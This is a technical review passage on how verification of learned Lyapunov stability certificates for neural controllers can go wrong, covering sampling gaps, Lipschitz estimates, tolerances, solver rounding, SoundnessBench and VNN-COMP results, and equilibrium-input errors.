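Between about 0.541 and 0.559 the push is stronger than the pull, and V rises. This gap takes up less than 2 per cent of the interval, but it lies in the path of every trajectory that comes from the right. Every trajectory that starts above 0.559, including the one from x = 1, moves down to 0.559, where push and pull cancel, and stays there. These trajectories account for 44 per cent of all starts. Those that start inside the gap climb to the same point, so 46 per cent of all starts end there.

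A hundred random test points all miss the gap about one time in six, and 500 all miss it about once in 7,400 tries. A miss becomes much more likely with more state variables. A box that covers the same 1.8 per cent of the range in each of six variables fills only 3 × 10⁻¹¹ of the domain, so a million random states would almost certainly miss it. So small a box would usually do less harm, though, because most trajectories in six dimensions could avoid it. A finer grid catches narrower gaps, but it can still miss any that are narrower than its spacing. Lu and colleagues' grid for the pendulum, with points 0.002 apart, would catch a gap of this width but could miss one a tenth as wide.

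### How a margin turns a grid check into a proof

To rule out a gap, the verifier needs a Lipschitz constant L for V′, which limits how much V′ can change per unit of distance. Let d be the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. If V′ is below −L · d at every grid point, then at any state x with nearest grid point xᵢ,

V′(x) ≤ V′(xᵢ) + L · d < 0.

Under a Lipschitz assumption, a finite number of tests can cover every state. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey of the field, lists this as one of the three most common ways to verify a learned certificate, along with statistical bounds and solvers. A later survey, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), explains that the assumption makes it possible to guarantee from finitely many samples that there are no violations, whereas a purely statistical guarantee allows a small share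 of violations.

Without the bump, the example is x′ = −x, and V′ = −x² changes at a rate of at most 2. On the grid with spacing 0.1, d is 0.05 and the required margin is 0.1. The grid points from 0.4 upwards pass, since V′ is −0.16 at 0.4 and lower at larger x. This proves that V falls everywhere from 0.35 to 1. The grid has to be finer closer to the target, and no grid works all the way to 0, so this method needs an excluded region as well.

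V′ changes at a rate of up to 58 on the bump's steep sides, so the margin becomes 58 × 0.05 = 2.9. V′ is never lower than −1 on the grid, so no grid point passes and the verifier correctly does not accept the certificate. Refining the grid would eventually put a point inside the gap.

The number of grid points required can grow exponentially with the dimension. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) uses the standard estimate that (2D/ε)ⁿ balls of radius ε are enough to cover a region of diameter D in n dimensions. With ε at a hundredth of D, that is 40,000 balls in two dimensions and 64 trillion in six. The paper uses random samples instead of a grid, but its bound on the violation still depends on L, because one error term shrinks with the square root of the number of samples and another is L times a distance.

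### When L comes from the same samples

When the true value of L is unknown, estimating it from the samples can produce a false positive. On the grid with spacing 0.1, V′ is steepest at x = 1, where its slope is 2. With L = 2, the margin is again 0.1, so the grid points from 0.4 upwards pass and the verifier reports that V falls everywhere from 0.35 to 1, a range that includes the gap.

On this grid, the systems with and without the bump give the same values of V′ to ten decimal places, but only one of them is stable. No calculation from those values alone, however careful, can distinguish the two systems. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as the formula for the dynamics.

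Liu, Zheng and Lu (2026) rely on this kind of estimate in *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis*. They study railway power networks in which several substations feed one overhead line, and they replace the usual solver with a grid check. Training runs up to 12 times faster than with solver-based methods, and they report a certified region for five substations, where they found the solver impractical. Their margin is L_V(1 + L_f) times the largest distance to a grid point. L_f should bound how fast the velocity changes from state to state, but they compute it only from the Jacobian at the equilibrium. L_V is the steepest slope of V at the grid points.

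Neither number is an upper bound for the whole region. In the bump example, this method gives L_f = 1 and L_V = 1, so the margin is 2d and the verifier accepts the gap. The railway result may still be correct. Its power equations use sines and cosines of angle differences, which have no hidden spikes, and a true bound on L_f would be easy to work out by hand. But V is a trained network, and nothing in the check limits its slope between the grid points.

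An estimate of the steepest slope from samples can be too low but never too high, which is dangerous because a proof needs an upper bound. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025), which certifies safety rather than stability, suggests estimating the constant of the closed loop from many random pairs of states and calls the result a lower bound. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) includes a lemma showing that such an estimate reaches the true value only in the limit. With limited data, the estimate holds at best with some level of confidence.

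*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) tests what happens when the constant is wrong. Its method uses a few samples and a declared Lipschitz bound to check whether a planned motion avoids an obstacle. It first tests whether any pair of samples contradicts the bound, which can refute the bound but cannot confirm it. In one experiment, the slope measured over the region was almost 32 times the declared bound, close to the ratio of 58 to 2 in the bump example. No pair of samples contradicted the bound, and the method certified a plan whose trajectory hit the obstacle. When the experimenters halved the declared bound again, the test rejected it in only 9 of 140 conditions.

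Bounds that support a proof come from the formulas for the dynamics and the networks. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) bounds the Jacobian of the known dynamics over the whole operating region, and it bounds the slope of V with a method that guarantees upper limits for neural networks. *FI-ODE* (2022) builds its network from orthogonal layers, which never stretch distances, so the Lipschitz constant of its dynamics is 1.

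### Gradient search

Gradient search, which climbs V′ from many starting states, can find gaps that a grid misses. In the example, V′ rises towards the bump from the right, so a search that starts anywhere above 0.526 and takes small steps ends at the top of the bump, where V′ is 0.36. The gap covers under 2 per cent of the interval, but 47 per cent of the starting points lead to it.

Much of that success is luck, however. Searches that start below 0.526 climb towards the target and find nothing. If every step has a fixed length of 0.1, a search that starts at 0.6 goes to 0.5 and jumps over the gap. Searches that start to the right of the bump also depend on the slope there leading towards the bump. If V′ rose towards x = 1 there instead, only the 5 per cent of searches that start within about 0.025 of the bump's centre would find it. With a bump a tenth as wide, only about 0.6 per cent of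 searches would find it, and 45 per cent of trajectories would still get stuck.

So a counterexample from gradient search is conclusive, but a search that finds none proves nothing, however many starting points it uses.

*Neural-NPV Control*, from March 2026, uses an acceptance test that tolerates violations in a small share of searches, such as 1 per cent. The method runs a million searches inside the claimed region and counts only violations above 0.001. For both the pendulum and a six-dimensional quadrotor, about 1 per cent of the searches, or roughly 10,000 per system, ended at a state where V did not fall as fast as the condition requires.

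V may still decrease at those states, but too slowly, and all of the millions of simulated trajectories converged. The 1 per cent figure is hard to interpret because it measures the share of searches that end in a violation, which depends on the shape of V′ and the step size as much as on the size of the bad region. It is not the share of states where the condition fails, or the share of starts from which the controller fails. With the modified bump above, 0.6 per cent of searches would find a violation and the pair would pass.

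The paper gives a practical reason for stopping short of a proof. V depends on the drifting parameters θ, such as the force of the wind on the quadrotor. A state belongs to the claimed region only if V is low enough for every possible θ, and the available verifiers do not directly accept a condition that contains a maximum. During training, the method approximates that maximum on a grid of 27 values of θ for the quadrotor, three for each component of the force. The paper calls this resolution sufficient because V is Lipschitz in θ. But whether 27 values are enough depends on the size of the Lipschitz constant, which the paper does not state. If the grid misses the true maximum, the claimed region includes states that should be outside it.

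### A level value from boundary samples

Sampling can also introduce an error after every state in the domain has passed the Lyapunov checks. As with the pendulum's ellipse, the certified region is usually the set of states where V is below its lowest value on the edge of the domain. Finding that value means searching infinitely many boundary states, and some methods use the lowest value in a sample instead. The lowest sampled value can be above the true minimum but never below it, so any error makes the certified region too large.

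For example, let V = x₁² + 10x₂² on the square with both variables between −1 and 1. The lowest value on the boundary is 1, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If the boundary samples closest to the x₁ axis have |x₂| = 0.25, the lowest sampled value is 1 + 10 × 0.0625 = 1.625. The ellipse V < 1.625 extends past the left and right sides of the square, to x₁ = ±1.27. The part inside the square has an area of 1.43, while the correct ellipse, V < 1, has an area of 0.99.

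The extra states are unsafe even if V falls at every state in the square. A trajectory can start at (0.9, 0.25), where V is 1.435, and leave the square at (1, 0.1), where V has fallen to 1.1.

A Lipschitz margin fixes this problem too. Along the right-hand edge between x₂ = −0.25 and 0.25, V changes at a rate of at most 5, and no state is more than 0.25 from the nearest sample. The true minimum there is therefore at least 1.625 − 5 × 0.25 = 0.375. A level of 0.375 is safe but well below the correct one, and more samples would raise it towards 1.

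### Black-box systems with a known bound

Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, greatly reduce the number of samples that a proof needs. They treat the closed loop as a black box: they can measure its velocity f at any state they choose but do not use a formula for it. They do assume a valid Lipschitz bound L for f. After a measurement at xᵢ, they know that at any other state x

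V′(x) ≤ ∇V(x) · f(xᵢ) + |∇V(x)| · L · |x − xᵢ|.

The first term uses the measured velocity, and the second allows for the possible change in velocity between xᵢ and x. V is a known formula, so dReal can check whether the right-hand side is negative throughout a small region, including between the samples.

The method divides the domain into triangles, or tetrahedra in three dimensions, with samples at their corners. If dReal finds a state where none of the corner samples gives a negative bound, the method measures the velocity there. If V rises at that state, the candidate is wrong and the learner proposes another. Otherwise the new sample divides the region into smaller ones with tighter bounds, so samples accumulate only where the proof is difficult.

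For the Van der Pol oscillator, this took fewer than 500 samples and 1.6 seconds. An earlier method by Zhou and colleagues used nine million evenly spaced samples for the same system. Hsieh and colleagues ran 28 tests on 12 systems with two or three state variables, eight of them on domains of three sizes, and proved stability in 21. In the other seven tests, their method gave up or ran out of time or samples. They then gave dReal the actual equations, and it confirmed that the last candidate in each case was a valid Lyapunov function.

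Steep dynamics caused one of those failures. A pendulum with a neural controller trained by Zhou and colleagues' method reacts so abruptly that its Lipschitz bound is 12,752. The check stopped without a proof after about 78,000 samples. Large domains are also a problem because they raise the bound. For one polynomial system, it grows from about 7 to 57,000 as the domain's radius goes from 1 to 10. The proof took 1,111 samples at radius 1 and about 93,000 at radius 5, but half a million were not enough at radius 10.

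For most of the test systems, Hsieh and colleagues computed L from the Jacobian of the equations, which a user with a real black box would not have. They suggest learning the bound from data, but as the bump shows, a learned bound is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Their method only checks existing controllers, and they doubt that it would train good ones because they suspect that a learner driven by counterexamples would settle on controllers that barely meet the conditions.

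### Networks with a built-in bound

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) trains the controller and V together and builds a Lipschitz bound into each network. The weights in each hidden layer cannot increase the distance between inputs, and a fixed factor sets the bound for the whole network. For the pendulum, that factor is 1 for V and 38 for the controller. Training can change the shape of the functions but cannot make either one steeper than its bound. V must also decrease under every disturbance, such as a gust of wind, up to a stated size.

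Like alpha-beta-CROWN, their verifier keeps splitting boxes until its bounds are tight enough. To get a bound, it evaluates the condition at the centre of a box and subtracts the most the value could change between there and a corner.

With only a Lipschitz constant, this method becomes impractical beyond two or three dimensions. The margin needed for unknown variation within a box shrinks only in proportion to the box's size, so the boxes must be very small. Wei and colleagues therefore also prove bounds on the second and third derivatives of V. If the slope at the centre is known and the curvature is at most 1, the unknown variation is at most half the square of the distance from the centre. A box can then extend 0.045 from its centre while keeping the unknown variation within 0.001, compared with only 0.001 if the slope is unknown but at most 1. In four dimensions, this reduces the number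 of boxes by a factor of about four million.

The table gives the times for the decrease condition, with the smallest networks they tried for V.

| System | State variables | Lipschitz constant only | With higher derivatives | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.17 s | 0.71 s | over 1 h in two of four runs |
| Cartpole | 4 | over 4 h | 13 s | over 4 h |
| Flat quadrotor | 6 | not reported | 8 min | over 6 h |
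| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 h | 9.5 h | over 12 h |

Alpha-beta-CROWN checked the decrease condition for the pendulum in about four seconds but stopped with numerical or internal errors on the other five systems in the study.

Wei and colleagues report a success rate of 100 per cent over 64 runs. They trained on each of the six systems with two or three Lipschitz bounds for V and four random seeds per bound. The certified regions range from about 72 per cent of the domain for the pendulum to 5 per cent for the cartpole. All of them leave out a ball around the target, with a radius between 0.05 and 0.5, so the claim is only that trajectories end up near the target.

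Training still sets their level value to the lowest value of V among a sample of boundary states. According to the paper, verification will then confirm the resulting region, but it checks only that V is positive, that the region contains the excluded ball, and that V decreases in the part of the region inside the domain. None of these conditions prevents the region from crossing the edge of the domain, as the ellipse with level 1.625 does.

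The repair would take almost no extra work, because the Lipschitz bound of V is already known. For the pendulum, the sampled level is 1.19 and V changes at a rate of at most 1. If every boundary state lies within 0.01 of a sample, lowering the level to 1.18 is enough to keep the region inside the domain.

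## Loose bounds, tolerances and solver errors

A verifier that covers every state, and not just a sample, usually works with approximate bounds. If a bound is loose but valid, the only error it can cause is rejecting a good controller-certificate pair. The verifier can accept a bad pair if someone adds a tolerance to make up for the looseness, or if the bound is invalid.

### Which way a loose bound errs

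Take the system x′ = x + u with the controller u = −1.5x and V = x²/2. Then

V′ = x² − 1.5x²,

which equals −0.5x². For x between 0.5 and 1, its highest value is −0.125, at x = 0.5.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, bounds the two terms separately. On this interval x² is at most 1 and 1.5x² is at least 0.375, so the upper bound is 0.625. That bound is correct but too loose to show whether V falls. The verifier therefore splits the interval into five cells of width 0.1. In the cell from 0.5 to 0.6, x² is at most 0.36 and 1.5x² is still at least 0.375, so the bound is −0.015. The bounds for the other four cells are lower, down to −0.215. All five are negative, which proves that V falls on the whole interval.

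Loose bounds could not have made the verifier accept wrongly at any stage. A valid upper bound is never below the true maximum, so a negative bound on a cell means that V′ is negative throughout that cell. Loose bounds do increase computing time and cause false alarms and "unknown" verdicts.

The same holds for dReal. Its answer "unsatisfiable" is exact, but "δ-satisfiable" means only that some state satisfies the loosened condition V′ ≥ −δ, where δ is the solver's precision. In the example with δ = 0.2, dReal may return x = 0.5 as a counterexample, although V′ is −0.125 there. With δ = 0.1 it must return "unsatisfiable", because V′ is below −0.1 on the whole interval. Under this guarantee, called δ-completeness, dReal can return either answer only when the loosened condition has a solution and the exact condition V′ ≥ 0 has none.

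*Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) applies the idea to stability. The procedure returns either that the system is stable or that a numerical perturbation of at most δ makes it unstable. Both results can be correct for a barely stable system, but the "stable" result is again exact.

### Tolerances

Near the target, the simple interval bound for the pendulum was 10h² on a box that extends h in each direction, so it never proves a decrease. If the verifier ignores violations of up to, say, 0.01, it can finish once h is below 0.03, without excluding a ball around the target. This tolerance is harmless for the pendulum, because V really does decrease. But the verifier cannot distinguish an apparent violation caused by its loose bound from a real one of the same size.

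Consider x′ = 0.001x with V = x² for x between −1 and 1. The target x = 0 is unstable, and V increases at the rate 0.002x² at every other state. The violation is therefore at most 0.002, and a verifier with a tolerance of 0.01 accepts the pair. The state doubles every 693 time units, so a trajectory that starts at 0.5 leaves the domain after that time. This false positive can occur without an excluded region or a gap between samples. A short simulation can easily miss it too, since the state grows by only 1 per cent in ten time units.

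The verifier can also accept a system that grows quickly, because the size of a violation depends on the scale of V. For x′ = x, the state doubles every 0.69 time units. With V = 0.001x², V′ is 0.002x², the same as before, so the same verifier accepts. Any controller passes such a test if V is small enough, and training may well shrink V, since doing so reduces a loss that penalises violations. A tolerance on V′ therefore means little unless the paper also gives typical values of V.

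A tolerance τ can still be part of a proof if the condition also demands a proportional decrease:

V′ ≤ −κV + τ.

This condition forces V to fall wherever V is above τ/κ. If it holds on a sublevel set whose level is above τ/κ, every trajectory that starts there converges to the set where V ≤ τ/κ. With κ = 0.1, τ = 0.01 and V = x², that set contains the states within about 0.32 of the target. The slow-growth example violates the condition at every state farther than 0.313 from the target. As with an excluded ball, the result is convergence to a neighbourhood of known size.

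### Bounds that are not valid

A verifier that uses mixed-integer programming needs upper and lower limits on the input of each ReLU unit. If z is the input, y the output, and L and U are the limits, the usual encoding is

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ U·a,  y ≤ z − L(1 − a),

where a is 0 or 1. With a = 1 the unit passes z through, and with a = 0 it outputs zero. The encoding is exact as long as z really stays between L and U.

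If U is too small, the constraints exclude some states. Let x′ = −x + 2 max(0, x − 0.5) for x between 0.1 and 2, again with V = x²/2. Above 0.5 this is x′ = x − 1, so trajectories that start above 1 move away from the target. The input of the ReLU unit is x − 0.5, which reaches 1.5. Suppose U is set to 0.4, perhaps because someone computed it for a smaller domain and did not update it. For any x above 0.9, the constraints then require y to be at least x − 0.5 and at most 0.4, which is impossible. The solver therefore searches only the states up to 0.9, finds that V falls at all of them and reports that no violation exists. This is correct for the problem it was given, but that problem omits more than half of the interval. Bounds estimated from sampled states can be too small, as can Lipschitz constants estimated that way.

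Rounding can also invalidate a bound. Single-precision numbers, which many neural network programs use, carry about seven significant digits. In single precision, 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸, so (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ − 0.5 comes out as −0.5 when the true value is +0.5. A trained network rarely contains numbers this large, but if a certificate passes by a very small margin, much smaller errors can change the sign of that margin. Rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down prevents this, but it takes extra work and slightly loosens the bounds.

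Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same counterexample could give different network outputs on different hardware. Some counterexamples violated the property by such a small margin that they did so on the machine that found them but not on the machine that scored them.

### A stability prover and an unstable system

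The University of Oldenburg's *Stabhyli* page describes Stabhyli as a program that automatically proves the stability of hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes. The program searches for Lyapunov functions by numerical optimisation. *Verifying a PI Controller using SoapBox and Stabhyli*, by Möhlmann, Hagemann and Rakow, mentions extra processing steps before and after the search that counteract numerical problems.

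These steps are not always enough. In *Verifying Switched System Stability With Logic*, Tan, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) gave Stabhyli a system with two modes and no switching between them. One mode is x′ = −x, which converges to 0. The other is x′ = −x + 1, restricted to states within 10⁻⁹ of 0. In that mode the state moves away from 0 at a speed of about 1, so 0 is not an equilibrium. With its default settings, Stabhyli printed "The hybrid system is stable".

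Its Lyapunov function for the unstable mode was roughly

V = 2.4 × 10⁻⁸x² − 2.9 × 10⁻¹²x.

This is negative at every positive state of the mode, so the condition V > 0 fails on half of it. But V never goes below about −3 × 10⁻²¹, which is far too small for a numerical optimiser to detect. Tan and colleagues constructed the example deliberately, and an unstable region two billionths wide would not matter in a real machine, but the example shows that the program's success message is not a proof.

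The second, more ordinary case in the same paper is a car's cruise controller with six operating modes, one of the example systems that come with Stabhyli. For the mode that holds the car at its set speed, Stabhyli returned a V with a stray linear term whose coefficient is about 10⁻¹³. This term makes V negative at some states close to the target, by about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ at the one that Tan and colleagues give. They deleted the tiny terms and verified the corrected V in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that uses exact arithmetic. The controller was good although its original certificate was wrong, so this was a lucky acceptance.

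Deleting small terms may not give a valid certificate, so the result still needs an exact check. In the two-mode system, deleting the linear term leaves V = 2.4 × 10⁻⁸x². An exact check rejects this V too because, although it is positive away from the target, it increases over time to the right of the target, at a rate of at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

### Planted counterexamples

Programmers can also implement a valid method incorrectly. Such faults are hard to find because, for difficult problems, nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proving every property in a set about vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network. No competing tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou called.

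Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount this case in *SoundnessBench* and offer a test with known answers. They trained networks to contain violations and then checked whether verifiers "proved" that there were none. The networks are classifiers, and the property is that every input within a set distance of an example gets the same label as the example. For each network, they chose ten examples and picked a counterexample near each one. One part of the training loss made the network mislabel the ten counterexamples by a small margin. The other part trained it to withstand gradient search everywhere else.

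All 260 planted inputs became real counterexamples. Zhou, Shen and colleagues then attacked each region with 1,000 gradient searches of 5,000 steps, plus a second suite of attacks, and kept only the cases where every attack failed. That left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. The networks were trained to defeat such searches, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often searches fail on ordinary networks, but a long gradient search can still miss a real violation.

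They tested four verifiers, two of them with two ways of splitting the problem and one in two versions. The table converts their percentages into numbers of counterexamples.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting on ReLU units | 10 of 206 | average pooling |
| alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting the input region | 7 of 206 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on ReLU units | 10 of 206 | average pooling |
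| NeuralSAT, splitting the input region | 4 of 206 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | tanh units, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | none |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | none |

The last two do not support vision transformers, which account for 20 of the counterexamples.

Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of an image with its mean. The library's code treated the window's step as always equal to its width, so it returned wrong bounds, without a warning, when the two differed. Its developers fixed the fault after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect that its connection to a commercial optimiser caused Marabou's error, but the cause remains unknown.

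A zero in the table is limited evidence that a verifier is sound, because each verifier had only 100 seconds per case and one that runs out of time cannot give a false proof. In the simplest group of convolutional networks, PyRAT proved 25 per cent of the examples without a planted counterexample, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved up to 45 per cent. The more proofs a verifier can finish, the more chances this test has to expose an error.

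### The 2025 competition

The 2025 competition included a new set of problems modelled on SoundnessBench. It used a plain ReLU network with fully connected and convolutional layers, and every problem had a counterexample. The original benchmark mixed in ordinary examples so that developers could not assume a counterexample existed, but the published description of the competition version reveals that every problem has one.

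A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. The organisers generally did not know whether a property held, so a proof counted as correct unless another tool produced a valid counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues scored the results twice. The first scoring accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property on the organisers' machine, and the second also accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 10⁻⁶. The totals below cover all 16 sets of problems in the main track and count missing counterexamples as incorrect results.

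| Tool | Incorrect, exact scoring | Incorrect, with tolerance | Accepted proofs, exact scoring | Accepted proofs, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 810 | 810 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |

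This tolerance has the opposite effect to a tolerance on the Lyapunov conditions. It makes counterexamples easier to accept, and so overturns proofs. For every tool, the number of incorrect results rises by as much as the number of accepted proofs falls. Some of the overturned proofs may be right, because a property can hold by a margin of less than 10⁻⁶.

Alpha-beta-CROWN had no incorrect result under either scoring. It may still have produced false proofs on the planted problems, because such a proof counted as an error only if some tool found a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues mention scoring against answers known in advance only as an idea for future competitions. SobolBox, the only one of the seven tools that relies purely on sampling, came last. It evaluates the network at well-spread points, improves the most extreme ones by local optimisation, and reports that the property holds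 if none of them violates it. Its developer calls that verdict "high-confidence but unsound". Even under the exact scoring, up to one in twenty of its verdicts that a property holds were wrong, counting only errors that another tool exposed.

### From classifiers to Lyapunov conditions

These tests are only partly relevant to Lyapunov verification. The known faults involve average pooling, tanh units and vision transformers, whereas controllers and Lyapunov functions are mostly small, fully connected networks. None of the verifiers gave a false proof for any of the 31 counterexamples hidden in fully connected ReLU networks. The tanh fault is more relevant because many trained controllers use tanh, but it affected only the 2023 version of Marabou.

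A Lyapunov condition also contains operations that a classifier does not. The verifier has to bound the gradient of V, its product with the velocity, and the sines, cosines and quotients in the equations of motion. SoundnessBench includes products and quotients in its vision transformers, but none of its networks contains sines or cosines, and its properties concern a network's outputs, not its gradient. The pooling fault went unnoticed because earlier tests had not used that layer in that way, and a similar fault could go unnoticed in a rarely used trigonometric bound.

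The 2025 competition included two sets of control problems. In the first, tools must determine whether a Lyapunov function V for a drone's controller decreases at states where V lies between two given values. To keep the problem simple, its designers replaced the drone's equations with a ReLU network trained to imitate them, which removes the sines and cosines. The second set covers safety certificates for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Neither set has planted counterexamples, so an error that every tool shares would go unnoticed. A SoundnessBench for stability would need closed loops that are known to fail, each paired with a V whose violations are hard to find. The narrow bump and the slow-growth system are simple examples it might contain.

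### Exact enumeration

One response to loose bounds is to choose a V that needs fewer bounds. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, November 2026) uses a ReLU network for V. The network divides the domain into flat-sided pieces, and on each piece V is a linear function plus a constant. The lowest value of V on a piece is therefore at one of its corners, so checking the corners is enough to determine whether V is positive. The gradient of V is constant on each piece, so V′ is the dot product of that gradient and the velocity f(x), and the verifier only has to bound f.

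In one dimension, V = |x| has two pieces, with slopes −1 and 1. For x′ = 0.001x, V′ on the right-hand piece is 0.001x, which is positive. The method has no tolerance that would let this slow growth pass, so it returns a counterexample.

Hyperlyve lists all the pieces and checks them in parallel. It took 3 to 143 seconds on valid certificates. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, took 10 to 140 seconds on most systems. It reached the one-hour limit on a robot arm with four state variables and on epidemic models with seven to ten state variables. The runner-up, Vibecheck, also timed out on those systems, and on the epidemic models with four to six state variables.

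Yarbrough and colleagues prove that their algorithm is sound, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic and the program uses floating-point numbers. The program excludes a box around the target that extends 10⁻⁶ in each direction. This is much smaller than the radii of about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹ that they list for three competing methods, and a circle like the one in the earlier example would fit inside only if its radius were at most 10⁻⁶. The program also discards any piece too thin to contain a ball of some minimum radius. The proof doesn't cover this step, though it probably matters little in practice. The bounds on f come from auto_LiRPA, so a fault in that library could affect both Hyperlyve and alpha-beta-CROWN.

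Listing a ReLU network's linear pieces can also produce errors. RPM, an older program for this task, returned incorrect results on both Lyapunov networks in the comparison because it cannot handle many boundaries crossing at one point. Such crossings are normal in a ReLU Lyapunov function, since the function must have a corner at the target.

The paper also claims more than its tests establish. It certifies the whole box, and counts this as an advantage over methods that certify a smaller region of attraction. But it checks only that V is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and falling, and never that trajectories stay in the box. One of its test systems is

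x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂,  x₂′ = −x₂,

with both variables between −10 and 10. A trajectory that starts at (10, 10) leaves the box immediately, and x₁ climbs to about 8,100 before it comes back. It does come back, because this system is known to converge from every state, but the check inside the box could not have shown that.

The method works with existing controllers and does not train them. Its Lyapunov networks are small, with at most 48 hidden units, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially. For the robot arm, V has 3,010 pieces, and finding a valid one took 53 minutes.

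### Proofs that a second program checks

Another response is to find a candidate V with a fast numerical program, then confirm every step of the proof with a separate checker that has a small, well-tested core. A rounding error in the first program can then waste time but cannot produce a false positive.

KeYmaera X works this way. Tan and colleagues tried it on ten switched systems from the literature and completed the proofs for eight. For two of the ten, the numerical search returned a V with rounding problems. In one of these cases, a V from the literature passed the check instead; in the other, they found no suitable V, so the system stayed unproved. A program that accepted its optimiser's output without checking it might have reported both as successes.

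Exact checking takes a lot of computation, however. The ten systems have two or three state variables, and their Lyapunov functions are short formulas. One proof did not finish because it needed a 15-term polynomial to approximate an exponential. The Lean proofs in *LLM2Cert* also cover formulas, not trained networks.

Some neural network verifiers can produce a proof that a second program can check, but Zhou, Shen and colleagues point out that each such method is tied to one verifier. Kaulen and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Even with a proof, a checker can confirm only that the conclusion follows from the equations it receives, not that those equations describe the system the controller will actually run.

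## Correct proofs about the wrong closed loop

If the formula given to a solver leaves out a motor's limit, or assumes that the controller reacts continuously when it acts ten times a second, the proof can be correct and the controller can still miss its target.

### The input that holds the target

A system's target is an equilibrium only if the controller outputs u* there, where u* is the input that holds the system at the target. For a hovering drone, u* is the rotor thrust that balances its weight, and for a car on a circular path, it includes the steering angle that keeps the front wheels turned into the curve.

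The Lyapunov theorem assumes an equilibrium, and Chang and colleagues state this assumption in their stability proposition. Wang and Fazlyab (2024) make the same assumption in *Actor-Critic Physics-Informed Neural Lyapunov Control*, where they train a neural controller and its certificate together. Neither paper includes it among the conditions that dReal checks.

A complete check of the decrease condition would expose the error anyway. Put the target at the origin, and suppose the closed loop has a nonzero velocity c there. Take V = ½xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive away from the origin. Its gradient is Px, so V′ = xᵀP f(x). At the point x = sc, with s small and positive, the velocity f(x) is still close to c, so

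V′ ≈ s · cᵀPc > 0.

V therefore rises at points arbitrarily close to the target. The same holds for any V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, because a trajectory that starts at the target leaves it, and V must rise along the way. A sound verifier can miss this only if it skips the region around the target or tolerates small violations there.

Li and colleagues audited both methods in an appendix. They ran the controllers that Wang and Fazlyab had released and found that none gave the right input at the target. The double integrator and the Van der Pol oscillator both need an input of 0 there, but their controllers output 0.3733 and −0.0633, respectively.

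The double integrator is a cart on a frictionless track, with position x₁, speed x₂ and a force u:

x₁′ = x₂,  x₂′ = u.

Suppose the controller is u = 0.3733 − k₁x₁ − k₂x₂, with k₁ and k₂ positive. The cart can rest only where its speed and the force are both zero, which is at x₁ = 0.3733/k₁. With k₁ = 10, every trajectory ends at this point, 0.037 from the target. With k₁ = 1, the resting point is 0.37 from the target.

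To see how an excluded ball hides this, let k₁ = k₂ = 10 and V = 0.525x₁² + 0.05x₁x₂ + 0.0275x₂². Then

V′ = −½(x₁² + x₂²) + 0.3733(0.05x₁ + 0.055x₂).

Without the offset, only the first term would remain, and V would fall everywhere except at the target. The second term makes V rise inside a small disc that touches the target and extends at most 0.056 from it. A verifier that excludes a ball of radius 0.06 finds no violation and accepts the pair.

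Li and colleagues call the guarantee vacuous in such cases. That is a little too strong, since the proof can still show that trajectories reach the excluded ball.

The error in *Neural Lyapunov Control* concerns the path-following vehicle. Li and colleagues found that, for both the pendulum and the vehicle, the published code uses a controller without a constant term. Such a controller outputs zero at the target, which suits an upright pendulum but not a vehicle that has to keep turning. An open issue on the project's GitHub page reports the same problem.

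The controller printed in the *Neural Lyapunov Control Appendix* is u = −0.8471dₑ − 1.6414θₑ, where dₑ is the distance from the path, θₑ the heading error and u the steering angle. The path is a circle of radius 1. In the usual model of such a vehicle, with speed v and length L between the axles, the heading error changes at the rate

v tan(u)/L − v cos(θₑ)/(1 − dₑ).

On the path with the wheels straight, this equals −v. The closed loop has a rest state only where dₑ is negative enough for the steering to match the curve. That state lies inside the excluded ball, whose radius is 0.1, only if L is below about 0.09. The appendix gives no value for L. With L = 0.5, the rest state is 0.4 from the path, well inside the checked domain. Nothing moves at a rest state, so V′ is zero there and dReal would have to return a counterexample. So either the vehicle was very short compared with its circle,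 or dReal checked different equations. The need for a constant steering angle may also explain why linear controllers could not fully stabilise a vehicle on a curved path in Lu and colleagues' tests.

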